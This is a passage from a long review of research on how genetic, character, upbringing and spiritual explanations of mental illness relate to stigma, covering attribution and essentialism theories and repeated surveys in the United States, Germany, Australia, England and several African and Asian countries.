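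The table gives each theory's predictions relative to the group that hears no cause. "Attribution" in the table includes Corrigan's fear route. The mixed-blessings account appears only under genes because it concerns biogenetic explanations.

| Explanation | Theory | Blame | Fear | Distance | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Attribution | Lower | Higher only if John seems more dangerous | Lower, unless fear rises | Higher |
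| Genes | Essentialism | No prediction | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Genes | Mixed blessings | Lower | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Bad character | Attribution | Higher | Higher only if John seems more dangerous | Higher | Higher if character seems fixed |
| Bad character | Essentialism | No prediction | Higher if character seems inborn | Higher if character seems inborn | Higher if character seems inborn |
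| Upbringing | Attribution | Lower for John, higher for the parents | Higher only if John seems more dangerous | Lower, unless fear rises | Higher if the damage seems lasting |
| Upbringing | Essentialism | No prediction | No increase | No increase | No increase |
| God's will | Attribution | Depends on what God is thought to intend | Higher only if John seems more dangerous | Depends on blame and fear | Depends on whether God might relent |
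| God's will | Essentialism | No prediction | No increase, unless God made John different | No increase, unless God made John different | No increase, unless God made John different |

Social distance after the genetic explanation would be the most informative result. Attribution theory predicts that respondents will be more willing to live near John, provided they don't also become more afraid, while essentialism predicts that they will be less willing. Pessimism is a poor test because both theories predict that it will rise, so finding more pessimism after a genetic explanation is not evidence for essentialism, although researchers sometimes interpret it that way.

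Weiner's theory distinguishes between causes a person controls and causes somebody else controls, and its predictions for upbringing depend on this distinction. If noisy roommates make a student fail an exam, the roommates could have prevented the failure but the student could not. John likewise couldn't choose how his parents raised him, so the theory predicts that people will sympathize with him and blame his parents. Explaining his illness by a bad upbringing can therefore harm his relatives by making his parents seem cruel. A genetic explanation can also harm relatives, but it may do so by making his sister seem risky to marry.

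Bad character could be the most stigmatizing explanation for John's condition, because it encourages people to blame him and because someone who thinks of character as inborn may also treat it as an essence. The prediction about blame is a weak test, though, since calling someone's character bad is already a way of blaming them.

### Weak points

Attribution theory bases its predictions on the properties people see in a cause, and people may see the same cause differently. Weiner notes that one observer may regard a person's effort as a passing state while another regards it as lifelong industriousness. This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute. If a genetic explanation fails to reduce blame, a defender can say that participants must have thought the condition was controllable. Researchers can rule this out only by asking participants how controllable and lasting they think the cause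 is, as well as how they feel about the person described.

Another difficulty is that people may have had no control over becoming ill but some control over what happens afterwards. *On Responsibility Inferences and the Perceived Moral Person*, also by Weiner, separates the onset of a stigmatised condition from its offset, meaning its end. Respondents might excuse John for having schizophrenia and still blame him for refusing medication. A biological explanation could even increase blame for the refusal by suggesting that an effective pill exists. The reverse can be true of lung cancer, which a smoker might have avoided but cannot end by quitting. A survey item about whether John is responsible for the illness will not measure whether respondents hold him responsible for its offset.

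The same distinction applies to pessimism. Respondents who believe that John's genes are permanent but that his medication works have no reason to be pessimistic. Both theories therefore have to account for what people believe about treatment in order to predict what they expect to happen to John.

Researchers also classify the locus of genetic causes differently. Mannarini and Rossi call these causes external because they are outside the person's control, but in Weiner's terms a gene is internal and uncontrollable, like low aptitude. Weiner associates internal, uncontrollable failures with scorn as well as sympathy, although with less confidence. People might therefore stop blaming John but still look down on him, and a scale that measures only blame and anger would not detect this.

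God's will is the hardest of the four explanations to classify because it can mean several things. If respondents think God is testing John, they see him as innocent and perhaps admirable, and the trial may end. If they think God is punishing John for a sin, they may blame him more than if they had no explanation, but still have hope for him because he can repent. Some believers explain madness by spirit possession, which God permits or fails to prevent. A possessed man is not to blame for what he does, but he may be terrifying, and a ritual might end his condition.

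People who attribute mental illness to possession may blame the ill person little but fear them a lot, even though possession involves no defective gene or brain. If so, this combination is not unique to biological explanations, and loss of control becomes a more likely source of the fear. A question that asks only how likely it is that John's situation is God's will would combine people whose reactions differ. Those reactions could cancel out, making the belief appear unrelated to stigma.

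Schwarz, in *Problems and Prescriptions in Psychiatric Explanation*, argues that there is little independent evidence that essentialist intuitions cause people's reactions to biological explanations, and cites 2020 experiments by Peters and colleagues that looked for the influence of these intuitions and did not find the expected effects. Essentialism also doesn't easily explain the views of mental health professionals, who generally reject the idea that disorders have a single essence and can list many causes for each, but still tend to think therapy is less useful when they believe a condition has a biological basis. A defender of the theory can reply that the bias is unconscious, which may be true but makes the theory harder to test.

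Schwarz proposes instead that people infer from an explanation what sort of problem they are dealing with. Suppose a student fails an exam that was entirely about Hegel. "The exam was all about Hegel" and "I didn't study Hegel" describe the same causes, but the first suggests that the department should change the exam and the second suggests that the student should work harder. Similarly, a biological explanation of depression presents it as a biological problem that needs a biological remedy. This could explain why clinicians who accept that depression has many causes still favour drugs after reading a biological explanation.

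Schwarz also accepts that a simpler inference may play a part, since people who hear about only one cause may reasonably assume it is the main one. Researchers could test this by telling every participant that John's illness has several causes, then describing a different one in detail to each group.

The proposal explains treatment choices better than it explains pessimism or fear. Pneumonia is plainly a biological problem, but most people expect someone who catches it to recover and do not fear that the person will attack them.

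## Repeated national surveys of causal beliefs

The biological campaigns were in effect an unplanned national test of these theories. Attribution theory suggests that if more people came to believe that genes and brain chemistry cause mental illness, the public would become more accepting of those who have it, unless it also became more afraid of them, while essentialism suggests that the public would become less accepting. Researchers have tracked both causal beliefs and acceptance in the United States since 1996 and in western Germany since 1990, asking a new sample of adults the same questions each time.

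### The campaigns and their critics

The biological message was both an advocacy slogan and official policy in the United States. As *"A Disease Like Any Other"?* recounts, one of the main recommendations of the President's New Freedom Commission on Mental Health (2003) was to reduce stigma, partly by teaching the public about neurobiological causes. Some people in medicine soon said that stigma was fading, but they relied on anecdotes and unsystematic observation.

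The Surgeon General's 1999 report called research a weapon against stigma but cautioned that greater public knowledge did not appear to have lowered stigma in most recent studies. In 2006 the psychologist John Read and colleagues reviewed research on schizophrenia and argued more broadly against the slogan "an illness like any other". They concluded that biological explanations were associated with more fear of patients and a stronger desire to keep away from them, and they urged campaigners to find alternatives.

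### Three waves of American interviews

In the US National Stigma Studies, trained interviewers visited households across the continental United States, using paper questionnaires in 1996 and computers in 2006 and 2018. The response rate fell from 76.1% in 1996 to 71.2% in 2006 and 59.5% in 2018. Each respondent heard a description of one person, so only a few hundred people judged each condition in each wave. With samples that small, a difference of 7 or 8 percentage points between two waves can easily arise by chance.

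The table gives the 2010 paper's results for the first two waves, as percentages of those who heard each vignette. It counts "don't know" answers as willingness to have contact.

| Response, 1996 → 2006 | Schizophrenia | Depression | Alcohol dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic problem likely | 61 → 71 | 51 → 64 | 58 → 68 |
| Chemical imbalance likely | 78 → 87 | 67 → 80 | 59 → 68 |
| Bad character likely | 31 → 31 | 38 → 32 | 49 → 65 |
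| Should see a psychiatrist | 90 → 92 | 75 → 85 | 61 → 79 |
| Unwilling to work with the person | 56 → 62 | 46 → 47 | 72 → 74 |
| Unwilling to have the person next door | 34 → 45 | 23 → 20 | 44 → 39 |
| Unwilling to have the person marry into the family | 65 → 69 | 57 → 53 | 70 → 79 |
| Violence towards others likely | 54 → 60 | 33 → 32 | 65 → 67 |

Belief in biological causes spread. After adjusting for changes in the population, Pescosolido and colleagues found that belief in genetic causes rose by 11.8 percentage points for schizophrenia, 13.0 for depression and 10.9 for alcohol dependence. Belief in a chemical imbalance rose by similar amounts, then fell after 2006, though apparently only slightly. In the General Social Survey's raw counts for all vignettes combined, 72% of respondents thought an imbalance likely in 2006 and 70% did in 2018. The 2022 umbrella review that publicised the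 weakness of the serotonin theory cannot explain this fall, because it came later.

Between 1996 and 2018, the share of Americans who blamed alcohol dependence on bad character rose by 18.2 points, with most of the rise occurring by 2006. The share who regarded it as part of the normal ups and downs of life rose by 11.3 points. Blame and genetic explanations rose together, which attribution theory would not predict. People may think that genes make someone vulnerable to alcohol dependence and that bad character explains why that person doesn't stop drinking, but the survey has no question that would test this.

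Acceptance did not improve for any of the three conditions between 1996 and 2006. It clearly got worse in two cases, as more people were unwilling to live next door to someone with schizophrenia or to have someone with alcohol dependence marry into the family. The first broad improvement came between 2006 and 2018, and only for depression. Unwillingness to work with the person fell by 18.1 points, to socialise by 16.7, to accept a marriage into the family by 14.3, to live near a group home by 10.4 and to make friends by 9.7. (These figures count "don't know" as unwilling.) Unwillingness to live next door was already low and did not fall significantly.

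People became more afraid of violence from those with schizophrenia between 1996 and 2018. Pescosolido and colleagues report the rise in perceived dangerousness as 15.7 points in their results but about 13 points in their discussion. They don't explain the difference, but the smaller number may be the change before adjustment for demographics. On either figure, more than half of the rise came after 2006. The change over the whole 22 years was statistically significant, but neither the 1996–2006 change nor the 2006–2018 change was significant alone.

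The improvement for depression was broad. Pescosolido and colleagues estimated that unwillingness to work with a depressed person fell from 47% to 29% among women and from 46% to 29% among men. The overall trend did not differ significantly by sex, race, education or age, though some gaps appeared within single survey waves. In 2018, 27% of non-White respondents and 12% of White respondents were unwilling to have the person as a neighbour.

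Generational change may have helped reduce the desire for social distance from people with depression. On a combined scale of that desire, people born in 1987–2000 wanted less distance than their age and the year of the interview would predict. So did people born in 1937–1946, though by a smaller margin. Older people were consistently more reluctant to have the depressed person marry into the family. In 2018, an estimated 43% of 60-year-olds did not want this, compared with 32% of 20-year-olds.

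Pescosolido and colleagues think it unlikely that falling response rates created a false improvement. If tolerant people had become more likely than others to agree to an interview, attitudes to every condition should have looked better, but attitudes to schizophrenia looked worse.

### Biological belief, treatment and rejection

The trends show what the public as a whole believed, but not whether the same individuals held biological beliefs and rejected patients. To test this, the 2010 paper compared respondents within each wave who held the "neurobiological conception" (that the person had a mental illness with a biological cause) with everyone else, adjusting for age, sex, education and race.

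The biggest difference was in support for treatment. Among people who heard about depression in 2006, those with the neurobiological conception were 23 points more likely to recommend a psychiatrist and 30 points more likely to recommend medication. They were also 19 points more likely to expect violence towards others. Among people who heard about schizophrenia, those with the neurobiological conception had 2.2 times the odds of being unwilling to work with the person, but the 95% confidence interval (1.02 to 4.76) ranged from almost no effect to a very large one. The neurobiological conception was not associated with significantly less stigma on any measure, in either wave or for any of the three conditions.

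From this the paper concluded that biological beliefs help win support for services but do not make people more accepting. The evidence seems stronger for the first claim than for the second. Only four of the 30 comparisons on social distance (five kinds of contact, three conditions and two waves) were statistically significant. In all four, people with the neurobiological conception were more rejecting, but the other 26 included small differences in both directions. The evidence on danger was firmer. People with the neurobiological conception were more likely to expect violence towards others from the person with schizophrenia in both waves, and from the person with depression in 2006.

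The paper's definition of the neurobiological conception creates another problem. People who find the behaviour in the vignette alarming may call it a mental illness for that reason, so their fear may be what makes them more likely to be placed in the biological group. *What Is the Effect of an Inferred Mental Illness Label on Stigma?* (2024) reanalysed all three waves and found that inferring a mental illness affects how much distance people want, though the size of the effect varies between conditions. It also found that comparing people with the same level of contact improves the estimates. The 2010 paper did not adjust for contact.

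The link with treatment has a similar weakness, because people who know more about modern psychiatry may both believe in genetic causes and trust psychiatrists, without either belief producing the other. Support for treatment also doesn't always mean acceptance. Some people who favour hospitalisation may want the person to get better care, but others may want to keep the person away from the public. In *Effects of Attributing Serious Mental Illnesses to Genetic Causes*, an analysis of the 1996 wave, people who saw a genetic cause were more likely to recommend a mental hospital. Support for hospitalising the person with schizophrenia rose from 53% in 1996 to 66% in 2006.

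Some advocates have argued that fear can be useful. The psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey held that people who recognise the danger of untreated mental illness will support more money for the mental health system. In the 2010 paper, respondents who expected violence wanted more distance from the person but were not significantly more in favour of federal funding. The paper recommended that campaigns focus more on what people with mental illness can do and on their place in the community.

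The studies from other countries that the 2010 paper cites also had mixed results. Biological explanations were associated with a greater desire for social distance in Turkey, Germany, Russia and Mongolia, but not in Australia or Austria.

### What the trends cannot show

The change in Americans' beliefs could have had a real effect on stigma that was too small for the surveys to detect. Suppose that adopting the neurobiological conception of depression raises a person's chance of expecting violence by the full 19 points. The share of Americans with that conception rose from 54% to 67%, or 13 points, so the share of all Americans who expected violence would rise by only about 2.5 points (0.13 × 19). About 300 people in 1996 and 370 in 2006 answered the question about depression, so sampling error alone could move the measured change by about 7 points in either direction. A helpful effect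 of the same size would have been just as hard to detect.

Other influences may also have hidden an effect of the campaigns. News reports of violent crimes might have made people more fearful while the campaigns made them less so. The surveys did not record who had seen a campaign, and there was no similar population without campaigns to use as a comparison.

The earlier change in beliefs probably doesn't account for the later improvement for depression through a delayed effect. Even if every additional believer had switched from refusing a depressed colleague to accepting one, refusals would have fallen by 13 points, but they fell by 18.1. A more realistic effect would explain much less. Pescosolido and colleagues call the idea of a delayed effect premature because each wave interviewed different people. Nobody can therefore check whether the people who came to believe in brain chemistry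 by 2006 were the ones who became more accepting by 2018.

A panel study could check this by returning to the same people. But Angermeyer, Matschinger and Schomerus (2013), in *Attitudes towards psychiatric treatment and people with mental illness*, point out that so many participants would drop out over two decades that those left would no longer represent the population. They consider new samples better for measuring change in a whole society.

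### Germany

Their own surveys covered the states of the former West Germany, with 3,067 adults in 1990 (a 70% response rate) and 2,951 in 2011 (64%). About 1,000 people heard each vignette in each wave, roughly three times the American number, so these surveys can detect smaller changes. Respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale, and the percentages below combine the two points closest to "certainly a cause". The scale and wording differ from the American ones, so only the direction of change is comparable.

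| Response, 1990 → 2011 | Schizophrenia | Depression | Alcohol dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain disease is a cause | 53 → 62 | 39 → 30 | 28 → 21 |
| Heredity is a cause | 40 → 43 | 40 → 29 | 28 → 25 |
| Would recommend a psychiatrist | 65 → 81 | 54 → 67 | 43 → 52 |
| "He/she scares me" | 30 → 37 | 23 → 20 | 27 → 26 |
| "I react angrily" | 8 → 9 | 6 → 9 | 15 → 24 |
| Would reject as a neighbour | 19 → 29 | 16 → 15 | 36 → 31 |
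| Would reject as a colleague | 20 → 31 | 15 → 18 | 35 → 34 |
| Would reject as an in-law | 56 → 60 | 52 → 41 | 75 → 68 |

Germans became more likely to see schizophrenia as biological and less likely to see depression and alcohol dependence that way. Angermeyer and colleagues suspect that economic insecurity explains the change for depression. The share of Germans who saw work-related stress, including unemployment, as a cause of depression rose from 70% to 80%, and more had begun to call depressive episodes "burnout". The surveys included no question about why people held their views, so this explanation is a guess.

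The German results fit the mixed-blessings model in direction but not in size, and three conditions make a very small sample. As more of the public came to see schizophrenia as a brain disease, people grew more afraid and rejected the person more in all seven situations the survey covered. As fewer came to see alcohol dependence as a brain disease, people grew angrier. But the share who would not recommend the person with schizophrenia for a job rose by 18 points, while belief in brain disease rose by only 8 (the table suggests 9 because its percentages are rounded). Even if everyone who took up that belief had also become unwilling to recommend the person, this would not account for the whole increase, so something else must have made Germans more wary of schizophrenia.

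In the 2011 survey, Germans who gave biological explanations wanted more distance from people with schizophrenia or depression than other respondents did, but less from people with alcohol dependence. Alcohol dependence also made the public angriest. Biological explanations may therefore do the most good when people reject someone mainly out of anger and blame, and the most harm when they do so mainly out of fear. If so, campaigns that use these explanations could increase rejection, particularly of people with schizophrenia.

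The German surveys also weaken the case that people must believe in biological causes to support treatment. Recommendations to see a psychiatrist rose for all three conditions, although biological explanations became less popular for two of them. Recommendations to see a psychotherapist rose even more, from 46% to 71% for alcohol dependence. Germany expanded its outpatient services over those two decades, which may have made seeing a professional seem more normal, whatever people thought the cause was.

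In *Changes in mental illness stigma over 30 years* (2022), Schomerus, Schindler and colleagues extended the series for schizophrenia and depression to four waves, with 2,044 people in 1990, 4,005 in 2001, 1,984 in 2011 and 2,449 in 2020. The desire for distance from people with schizophrenia rose between 1990 and 2001. Neither this desire nor fear of them changed much between 2011 and 2020. Most of Germany's campaigns against stigma came after 2001, so they could not have caused the rise.

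### Australia and England

*Public stigma of mental illness in Australia* (Morgan, Ross and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to a repeated survey about depression and early schizophrenia, given by 1,967 Australian adults in 2011 and 1,984 in 2024. The comparison has no items on genes or brain chemistry, but it includes two statements that biological campaigns set out to refute: that the problem is a sign of personal weakness, and that it is not a real medical illness. By 2024, fewer than 10% of respondents agreed with either statement about either condition. Thirty years earlier, many Australians attributed mental illness to weakness of character, according to *Stigmatising Attitudes Towards People With Depression, Bipolar Disorder, Borderline Personality, ADHD*.

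Although that belief nearly disappeared, people were about as willing to have contact with the depressed person in 2024 as in 2011. For schizophrenia, the odds of refusing contact roughly doubled in each of the five situations, even though fewer people called such a person dangerous. The share of Australians unwilling to make friends with the person with schizophrenia rose from 12.0% in 2003 to 26.9% in 2024.

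A change in method could explain part of this. Interviewers questioned people face to face in 2003 and by telephone in 2011, while the 2024 respondents filled in an online form, where it is easier to admit to a prejudice. Morgan and colleagues reply that greater frankness should have affected answers about depression too. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because people may have had more hostility to hide about schizophrenia. The change for schizophrenia was also significantly larger than the change for depression in only two of the five situations, living next door and marriage. Morgan and colleagues also suggest that people who wanted to say "it depends" may have chosen "unwilling" because the questions about contact offered no neutral answer.

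In Australia, beliefs about danger and the desire for distance have twice moved in opposite directions. Between 2003 and 2011, people became more likely to think those with schizophrenia were dangerous but somewhat more willing to have contact with them. After 2011, both changes reversed. In Austria, people wanted less distance from those with schizophrenia in 2018 than in 1998 but thought them more dangerous. Corrigan's model, in which perceived danger leads to fear and fear leads to avoidance, may still describe individuals, since Australians with more stigmatising attitudes tended to want more distance. But a campaign that makes people with schizophrenia seem less dangerous may not make the public more willing to have contact with them.

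Ronaldson and Henderson (2026), in *One year later*, report that attitudes to mental illness in England improved between 2008 and 2019, during the national campaign Time to Change. The campaign ended in 2021, and by 2023 several attitudes had worsened. Knowledge and general attitudes worsened again in 2024, although responses to vignettes about depression and schizophrenia stayed stable. The timing suggests that the end of the campaign contributed to the decline, but the pandemic and other events happened in the same years.

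Schomerus (2025), in *Time trends in public stigma*, sees a common pattern across countries, with attitudes softening towards depression and hardening towards schizophrenia. The American surveys fit this pattern best. In Germany and Australia, the gap between the two conditions widened mainly because attitudes to schizophrenia got worse. Americans became more likely to give biological explanations for both conditions, so those explanations alone cannot account for the gap.

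### The American wave of 2024

The General Social Survey included its adult stigma questions for a fourth time in 2024, according to its *What's New in 2024*, so the 2018 wave that researchers have used as a benchmark for language models' answers is no longer the latest. The 2024 survey also repeated a set of vignettes about children, last used in 2002, and added three new conditions to them.

The raw counts for adults in the General Social Survey suggest that moral explanations continued to decline. The share of respondents who thought bad character was a likely cause (*charactr*) fell from 41% in 2018 to 38% in 2024, while the share who thought the person was likely to have a mental illness (*mentlill*) rose from 59% to 64%. These percentages combine all the vignettes and omit the weights that make the sample representative. Combining the vignettes could hide a rise for one condition and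 a fall for another, as happened with bad character between 1996 and 2006. The percentages also depend on how many people heard each vignette, and the vignettes listed in the *viglabel* variable include a drug problem as well as the three conditions in the trend papers.

The survey method also changed. Earlier respondents had all been interviewed in person, but in 2024 they could answer face to face, online or, if necessary, by telephone. The General Social Survey warns that differences from earlier years may reflect this change rather than a change of opinion. If people are franker online, the new method should have raised the share who blamed bad character, so the small fall in that share may be real. The same frankness could make the public look less willing to accept social contact than in 2018, even if attitudes had not changed.

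There is little other recent American evidence. Surveys by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found that adults aged 40 and over held less negative views of mental illness in 2024 than in 2021 and 2023, but these surveys belong to a different series. *Can We Leave the Children Out of It?*, a conference paper from August 2026, used the 2024 vignettes about children and found that stigma was related to respondents' political ideology. This seems to be partly because some respondents were more inclined to blame the child's character or the parents.

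## Surveys of spiritual, character, family and social explanations

The repeated national surveys come from rich Western countries and mainly track beliefs about biological causes. Researchers in Africa, Asia and migrant communities have asked more about spirits, divine punishment and weak character. Most of these surveys ran only once, and few tested whether people who hold such beliefs also show more stigma.

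### Malawi, Nigeria and Singapore

In *Attitudes towards mental illness in Malawi*, Crabb, Stewart and colleagues (2012) asked 210 patients and carers in the waiting rooms of a teaching hospital in Blantyre yes-or-no questions about "mental illness". Nearly all thought that alcohol or drugs (95.7%) and brain disease (92.8%) cause mental illness, and 82.8% thought that possession by evil spirits does, so at least three-quarters must have thought that both brain disease and possession are causes. Crabb and colleagues suggest that people may think spirits act on the brain directly, in which case the two explanations don't conflict.

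The sample doesn't represent Malawi, since almost half of the participants were attending a psychiatry or epilepsy clinic and the researchers excluded people who couldn't read. In a household survey in Nigeria that used the same questionnaire, only 9.2% cited brain disease and 30.2% cited possession. Contact with a hospital could explain why more of the Malawians believed in brain disease, but not why more of them also believed in possession. The Malawians weren't agreeing with every suggested cause, since only 21.9% cited God's punishment.

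*Perception and beliefs about mental illness among adults in Karfi village* (Kabir, Iliyasu and colleagues, 2004) surveyed 250 adults in northern Nigeria. Magic or spirit possession made up 18% of the answers about major causes, and divine wrath or God's will made up 19%. These are shares of answers, not of people, so they aren't comparable with the figures from Blantyre. No single percentage can represent what "Africans" believe, which makes it hard to set a human benchmark for language models. The models' own answers can also vary with the language of the question.

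However, mixed explanations seem to be common. The review *Traditional and faith-based healthcare in the management of psychotic disorders in Africa* describes interview studies in Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Zimbabwe. In all four countries, people explained psychosis mainly by witchcraft, magic and ancestral or evil spirits, but also mentioned stress, head injuries, infections and family predisposition, sometimes in combination.

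In the Blantyre survey, 63.3% of respondents were afraid to have a conversation with a mentally ill person and only 18.6% would marry one, but 68.5% could maintain a friendship with one. Just 8.1% would be ashamed if others knew they had a mentally ill relative. Crabb and colleagues did not compare people who believed in possession with people who didn't, so the results can't show whether that belief is linked to fear. Such a comparison would have been almost impossible for brain disease, because only 15 people rejected that explanation.

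A similar lack of disagreement weakens a null result from Singapore. In 2014, interviewers for *The Singaporean public beliefs about the causes of mental illness* read 3,006 residents a vignette about one of five conditions. Of these residents, 97.9% accepted psychosocial causes, such as stress, bereavement and childhood abuse; 83.5% accepted personality causes; and 37% accepted physical causes, meaning infections and allergies. None of these beliefs was associated with social distance. But only about 60 people rejected psychosocial causes, a small group to compare with the rest. The null result for personality causes is more informative, since about one person in six rejected those.

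The analysis also combined all five conditions, from alcohol abuse to dementia, which could have hidden effects that ran in opposite directions for different conditions. The researchers had dropped the questions about heredity and spirit possession, which did not fit clearly into any of the three groups, so the null result does not apply to those two explanations.

*Factor structure and predictors of causal beliefs about seven mental illnesses* (Tan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) reports a second national survey, with 4,195 interviews between 2022 and 2024. Acceptance of personality causes had fallen to 57.2%. The survey added vignettes about gambling and about depression with suicidal thoughts, but these can't explain the fall, because the figure was below 63% for every condition. Singapore had run several mental health campaigns between the surveys, which may have contributed. The 57.2% overstates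 moral judgement, because it includes people who chose "being a nervous person" but not "having a weak character". Tan and colleagues did not measure stigma.

### Minorities in Australia and Britain

Surveys of migrants and ethnic minorities have tested the link with stigma more directly, but with far fewer people. For *Mental illness stigma and associated factors among Arabic-speaking refugee and migrant populations* (2023), Chimoriya, Mohammad and colleagues surveyed 53 people in western Sydney who were about to take a course on mental health. The vignette described an Iraqi refugee, named Dawood or Miriam, who had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). About 70% of participants thought a weak character was a likely cause of such a problem, and about 30% thought the same of punishment from God.

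Neither belief was significantly associated with any of the four stigma scales, which measured secrecy, the view that the person is weak rather than ill, perceived danger and social distance. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real association. For each extra point on the social distance scale, the odds of citing weak character were 30% higher (confidence interval 4% lower to 76% higher).

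Birtel and Mitchell's survey about Dev, the man with depression, compared small White British and South Asian samples. The table shows how likely they thought each cause was, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and how these ratings correlated with their willingness to have contact with Dev. A negative correlation means people who rated the cause as more likely tended to be less willing. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

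| Cause | Average rating, White British | Average rating, South Asian | Correlation with willingness, White British | Correlation with willingness, South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own bad character | 1.63 | 1.93 | −0.43* | −0.17 |
| God's will | 1.29 | 1.70 | −0.17 | −0.46* |
| The way Dev was raised | 2.59 | 2.78 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Stressful circumstances | 3.98 | 4.26 | −0.07 | 0.22 |
| Chemical imbalance | 3.62 | 3.20 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
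| Genetic or inherited problem | 2.90 | 2.67 | 0.21* | −0.04 |

South Asians gave God's will and bad character higher ratings as causes of depression than White Britons did, but on average both groups thought these causes unlikely. Both groups rated stress highest. So it would be wrong to say that South Asians explain depression by religion and White Britons explain it by biology.

God's will was more strongly correlated with rejection among South Asians, and bad character was more strongly correlated with it among White Britons, but the samples are small enough for both differences to have arisen by chance. The true correlation for God's will among South Asians could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.7. South Asians were less willing overall than White Britons to have contact with Dev and thought him more likely to be violent. Birtel and Mitchell did not test whether beliefs about causes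 accounted for these differences.

### God's will, punishment, sin and possession

In surveys that cover several spiritual causes, people often accept one and reject another. In Blantyre, at least 60% of participants believed in possession but not in God's punishment. *Attitude, Literacy, and Social Stigma Toward Mental Illness Among Islamic Religious Leaders* surveyed imams in Bangladesh. More than 71% agreed that sinful acts can cause mental illness and about 68% that it comes from Allah as a test, but 55.1% rejected possession by jinn, the spirits of Islamic tradition. About 75% also accepted a chemical imbalance as a cause, so at least 46% accepted both an imbalance and sin.

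At least 39% of the imams thought both that sin can cause mental illness and that mental illness comes as a test, although only the first belief implies blame. An imam could consistently believe that some patients are ill because of sin and others as a test, but his answers about mental illness in general can't show which explanation he would give a particular person who came to him for help.

Tan and colleagues tried to measure spiritual beliefs in Singapore with two items, one on possession, supernatural causes or black magic and one on punishment or karma for bad deeds by the person or the family. Answers to the two items were related, but too weakly to form a reliable scale, so the researchers left both out of their main analysis. They suggest that people may think of karma as religious and black magic as paranormal, and recommend that future surveys consider treating the two separately.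 The karma item itself combines two ideas, because a patient punished for a relative's bad deeds has done nothing wrong.

There is little survey evidence on how each of these beliefs relates to stigma. The evidence on God's will is the South Asian result above, which concerns willingness to have contact with Dev. The same people's ratings of God's will were unrelated to how dangerous they thought he was (0.10) or to how much distance they wanted from people with depression in general (0.05). The evidence on divine punishment is the null result from Sydney.

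Sin has the clearest connection with blame, although the evidence comes mostly from interviews and stories. *His Main Problem Was Not Being in a Relationship With God* (Lloyd, Mengistu and Reid, 2022) asked 110 Christians in the United Kingdom to finish a story about a man with depression who enters his local church. In their stories, others reacted negatively when the man disclosed his depression. This method shows what participants find plausible, not how they would behave. Someone who writes about a harsh congregation may also be criticising it.

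Patients describe similar reactions. *I Was Embarrassed to Go and See a Counsellor*, a 2026 review of studies of people with diagnoses, quotes a Muslim patient who said that others blamed the illness on "how distant you are from God" and recommended prayer and reading the Quran. This explanation makes the illness seem controllable, because anyone can pray more. If a patient prays and doesn't recover, others may blame the patient for that too.

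Possession seems more connected with fear. In *Exploring the relationship between stigma and help‐seeking for mental illness*, a study of African-descended faith communities in the United Kingdom, some participants associated "madness" with violence and danger. One man said that people in his community learn to see mental illness as a curse or possession by the devil, and those who have it as "not completely normal as we are". Essentialism predicts that genetic explanations will separate "us" from "them" in this way, but here the separation accompanies a belief about spirits. The interviews can't show whether belief in possession creates the fear or whether frightening behaviour makes people think of possession.

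Explaining mental illness as possession may also relieve people of blame. *Contending with Spiritual Reductionism*, a study of evangelical Christians with mental distress, describes a common belief in "spiritual warfare", an ongoing battle between God and satanic forces that try to harm people. On this view, the patient could be a victim who deserves the congregation's protection. But if members think the patient's sin or weak faith let the demon in, they still blame the patient. A survey item on possession would need a second question about why the spirit chose this person.

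Two accounts of Nigerian research conflict on whether religious or magical explanations of mental illness go with more stigma or less. *Reducing the stigma of mental illness* describes a study by Gureje and colleagues of 1,163 people, 15.4% of whom held such views. It reports that this group was more tolerant and accepting than people who thought the causes were biological, psychological or social. Crabb and colleagues cite Nigerian research as linking religious and magical views with more stigma. If both are describing the same study, which seems likely, one of them has the result backwards. Neither account is reliable evidence about spiritual beliefs in general.

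### Religious communities and help-seeking

Religious communities can support people with mental illness as well as blame them. *How beliefs about demons shape the experience of mental illness* (Petrova, 2026) reports on interviews with evangelical Christians. Some found meaning in a demonic explanation, while others found that it kept them from medical care. Someone who believes an illness is part of a spiritual struggle may feel less alone, and a congregation that prays for a member is at least paying attention to them.

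The danger is that people turn to religious help instead of treatment. Among the imams in Bangladesh, 72.4% considered strong faith the best treatment, and 57.6% thought that Muslims should see a religious leader before a psychiatrist. Yet about 87% agreed that mental illness is a disease. People can therefore call a condition a disease without putting medical treatment first, contrary to what many campaigners assumed. In the Nigerian village, about 46% of respondents preferred orthodox medical care, even though spiritual explanations were common there.

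*Attitudes and Preferences Regarding Mental Illness and Treatment Among Christian and Religious/Spiritual-Unaffiliated* cites American research in which about 30% of Christians with a mental illness reported negative interactions after asking their church for advice, and about 21% of churches discouraged or forbade psychiatric medication. Most people did not report a negative interaction, but that doesn't mean the church helped them.

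People may be able to use religious support without giving up treatment. In *Using focus groups to inform a brief video intervention*, researchers asked Black people with psychosis what a video against stigma should contain. Participants said that relatives had explained their symptoms as demons or punishment from a higher power, and some had felt judged. Yet one wanted the video to show a man who was ill and could "use religion in it too". Chimoriya and colleagues also see religious leaders as a possible route into mental health services, because many Arabic speakers consult them first, but this will work only if the leaders refer people to those services.

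### Weak character and lifestyle

Surveys mostly link character explanations with more stigma, as attribution theory predicts. White Britons who attributed Dev's depression to bad character were more likely to expect violence from him (0.46), wanted more distance from people with depression (0.34) and would feel more shame about a depressed relative (0.41). *The Singaporean public beliefs about the causes of mental illness* cites an Australian national survey that also linked belief in a weak or nervous personality with social distance, for depression, schizophrenia, social phobia and PTSD. The Singaporean survey used similar questions but did not find this link.

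Such beliefs occur in more than one region. *Perceived causes of severe mental disturbance and preferred interventions* cites a study in rural Turkey in which about 60% of respondents thought that personal weakness might cause schizophrenia. Respondents who cite weakness may mean that someone is easily overwhelmed, not wicked, and this could be a reason for sympathy.

Scholze, Reich and colleagues surveyed 5,000 German adults online for *Lifestyle causal beliefs are associated with higher personal and perceived stigma* (2023). They asked about 13 possible causes of depression but removed "character weakness" from the analysis, because it is itself stigmatising and closely resembles an item in their stigma questionnaire. The other 12 fell into biogenetic, psychosocial and lifestyle groups. The lifestyle causes were worded more neutrally than in earlier studies.

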